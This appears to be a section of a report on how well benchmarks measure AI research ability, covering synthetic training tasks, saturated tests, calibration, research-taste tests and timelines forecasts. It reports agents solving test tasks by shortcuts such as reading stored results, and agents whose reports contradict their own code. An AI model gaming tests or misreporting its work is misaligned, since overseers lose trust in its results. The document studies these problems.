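Developers can write new training tasks much as evaluators write new test tasks, and they can now automate the work. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine learning topics, find a real dataset for each topic that needed one, and write instructions, starting code and a scorer. If the code failed, GPT-5 either repaired it or started again. This produced 555 working tasks without human help.

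GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. Cai and colleagues trained smaller models from the Qwen3 family to imitate the steps recorded in about 17,000 of its better attempts. They tested these models on MLGym, a set of machine learning tasks in the same format, and on MLAgentBench, which has different code and scorers. The table gives averages over three evaluation runs.

| Qwen3 model | Gain on MLGym | MLAgentBench before training | MLAgentBench after training |
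|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 5.7% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 billion weights | 9.1% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 14 billion weights | 5.9% | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The MLAgentBench scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 after training, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The trained models also did about 5% better than the untrained models on AutoResearch, where an agent adjusts the training program of a small language model to lower its loss, as in the fifty-changes task.

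Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain why the models improved after training. Only six of the 555 training tasks were even moderately similar to a test task by Cai and colleagues' measure. The models probably learned how to work on this kind of task. Before training, they often got stuck repeating edits that didn't help, and afterwards they tried other approaches.

Keeping a test task private doesn't stop an agent from practising on hundreds of tasks of the same form. Such practice makes the score overestimate research ability only if it helps more on the test than in real research. Cai and colleagues can't tell whether it does, because all three of their benchmarks have a scorer. They acknowledge that training by imitation teaches agents to act on feedback but doesn't directly reward exploration or new ideas.

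The selection of training examples could also strengthen a model's expectation that a solution exists. GPT-5 never beat the starting code on 195 of the 555 tasks. The selection method that worked best kept only attempts that beat that code, so it removed every attempt on those tasks. The resulting training data contains no examples in which the right decision is to report that nothing worked.

The Qwen3 models are far weaker than the leading models, whose developers don't publish enough about training to show how much of it uses tasks like these. METR's data from early 2026 contain one sign of uneven progress. On four public RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass, its success rate averaged 25%, while Opus 4.6 averaged 97%. Excluding the public tasks in METR's collection lowers the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7, but changes most models' horizons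 by only 5% to 10%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which counts against contamination as an explanation. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation. If the scores are legitimate, the model improved most where it had a number to optimise, as the invented agent did in its first upgrade. But this is one model and four tasks, and METR considers the result a reminder that a few tasks can change a time horizon substantially.

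### What a saturated test can still measure

Once agents score near 100% on a test, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead kept using an old test, CORE-Bench Hard, to see what else they could learn from it. In this test, an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and must get the code running, then answer questions about the results. The papers are public, so the tasks aren't contamination-proof, but test makers could study invented tasks in the same way.

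From the logs of successful agents, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors among the test's 45 tasks, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. The corrected version has 39 tasks, and the best agent still scored 100%.

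How much these faults distort a score depends on the agent's ability. If 10% of a test's tasks are unsolvable, an agent that could solve 20% of properly built tasks loses 2 percentage points, while one that could solve 95% loses 9.5. Unsolvable tasks therefore lower scores more as models improve. Shortcuts raise scores most when an agent can find them but cannot yet do the task properly. Few strong agents have usually attempted a newly invented task, so both kinds of fault may remain hidden.

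Removing faults can bias the scores. Nadgir and colleagues also prepared tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering. After a first round of corrections, they checked tasks that agents had failed and removed five more because of errors. Checking only failed tasks finds faults that lower scores but misses those that raise them. On the 19 remaining tasks, the best agents again scored near 100%.

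Scores still depend on the scaffold, even for better models. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 51.3% in another, CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Testing GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have underestimated it by more than 40 points. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but its results in them differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds tested.

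The agents' confidence in their answers is more relevant to research. After each run, Nadgir and colleagues asked five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were. On average the models were right 93% of the time but reported 32% confidence. They reported less confidence when more of their commands had failed, although the failed commands had nothing to do with whether the final answer was correct. None of the models seemed better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

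This is a small example of engineering improving while judgment does not. The evidence is weak because agents that fail only 7% of the time provide few wrong answers to compare. An agent that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones is still useful if a program checks its work, but in an open project somebody would have to check everything.

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time a saturated skill saves a researcher. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The work took 2.1 times as long without AI. The true speed-up is probably larger, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the sessions with AI, the agent needed no help after the start. However, the study measured only time, because the researchers had no verified answers to check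 the results against.

### Whether judgment is catching up

Closing the gap in the invented example takes better judgment, which few tests measure in the same way across many models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

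The 19 models came out between late 2025 and summer 2026. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the worst model scored about 41%. The newer Opus 5 scored near chance, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored that high. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement from one generation to the next.

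Some of the errors also look correctable. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when the models were not shown that question.

Other evidence suggests faster progress. In Anthropic's test on researchers' wrong turns, Claude Mythos Preview did clearly better than the best model from five months earlier. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

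The same model can match experts on one test of taste and score near chance on another. The tests differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that models learn judgment sooner where a program can check it. If so, a contamination-proof test that added checkable questions of judgment could still overestimate a model's judgment on questions that nobody can check. In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers.

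### Estimates of the remaining gap

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how far saturating a research test is from automating the work. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They started from the point when agents would score 1.5 on five RE-Bench tasks, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They then listed what an agent would still lack before it could do all the coding at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers.

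They and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated each gap in months of progress at the pace of 2024. These are their median estimates.

| What the agent still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
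| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialise in the company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become much faster and cheaper | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The third row most closely matches the inflation caused by clean specifications and automatic scoring. FutureSearch's estimate for this row is six times Jurkovic's, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from less than a month to almost four years. He combined rough guesses about how much agents lose without feedback, how much harder truly vague tasks are, and how much of the problem earlier progress would already have solved.

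Jurkovic also used METR's data on messy tasks, where agents reached a given success rate 7 to 15 months later than on cleaner ones. FutureSearch noted that agents in RE-Bench called the scorer 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts called it about three times. An agent that relies this heavily on the scorer may need to improve a lot before it can work without one.

According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch roughly accepted the estimate of when agents would saturate RE-Bench. So forecasters can largely agree about a test score and still differ by a large factor on what it means for real work. The estimates also cover only part of research, because the coder in this forecast does not have to come up with ideas or decide which experiments matter.

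A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that such forecasts have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent accepts the general warning but argues that it used to be more obvious that solving a benchmark would fall far short of automated coding. Later events partly support the critic. The 2025 list has no row for agents whose reports contradict their own code, a failure that turned out to be common in *Into the Unknown*. In a 2026 update, one of the AI Futures forecasters names "epistemics and alignment" as a plausible bottleneck.

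The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In May 2025, Lifland's median date from this method moved from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because he changed how the model treats diminishing returns. In December, he and his colleagues disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated the help from partly automated research and shifted the median by about nine months.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced the method and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

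The group now relies less on tests. Its forecasters say it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They give the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that automated coding needs an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

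log₂(19) × 5 = 21 months

Most of the uncertainty is in the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound on today's uplift. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. The AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three forecasts, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.
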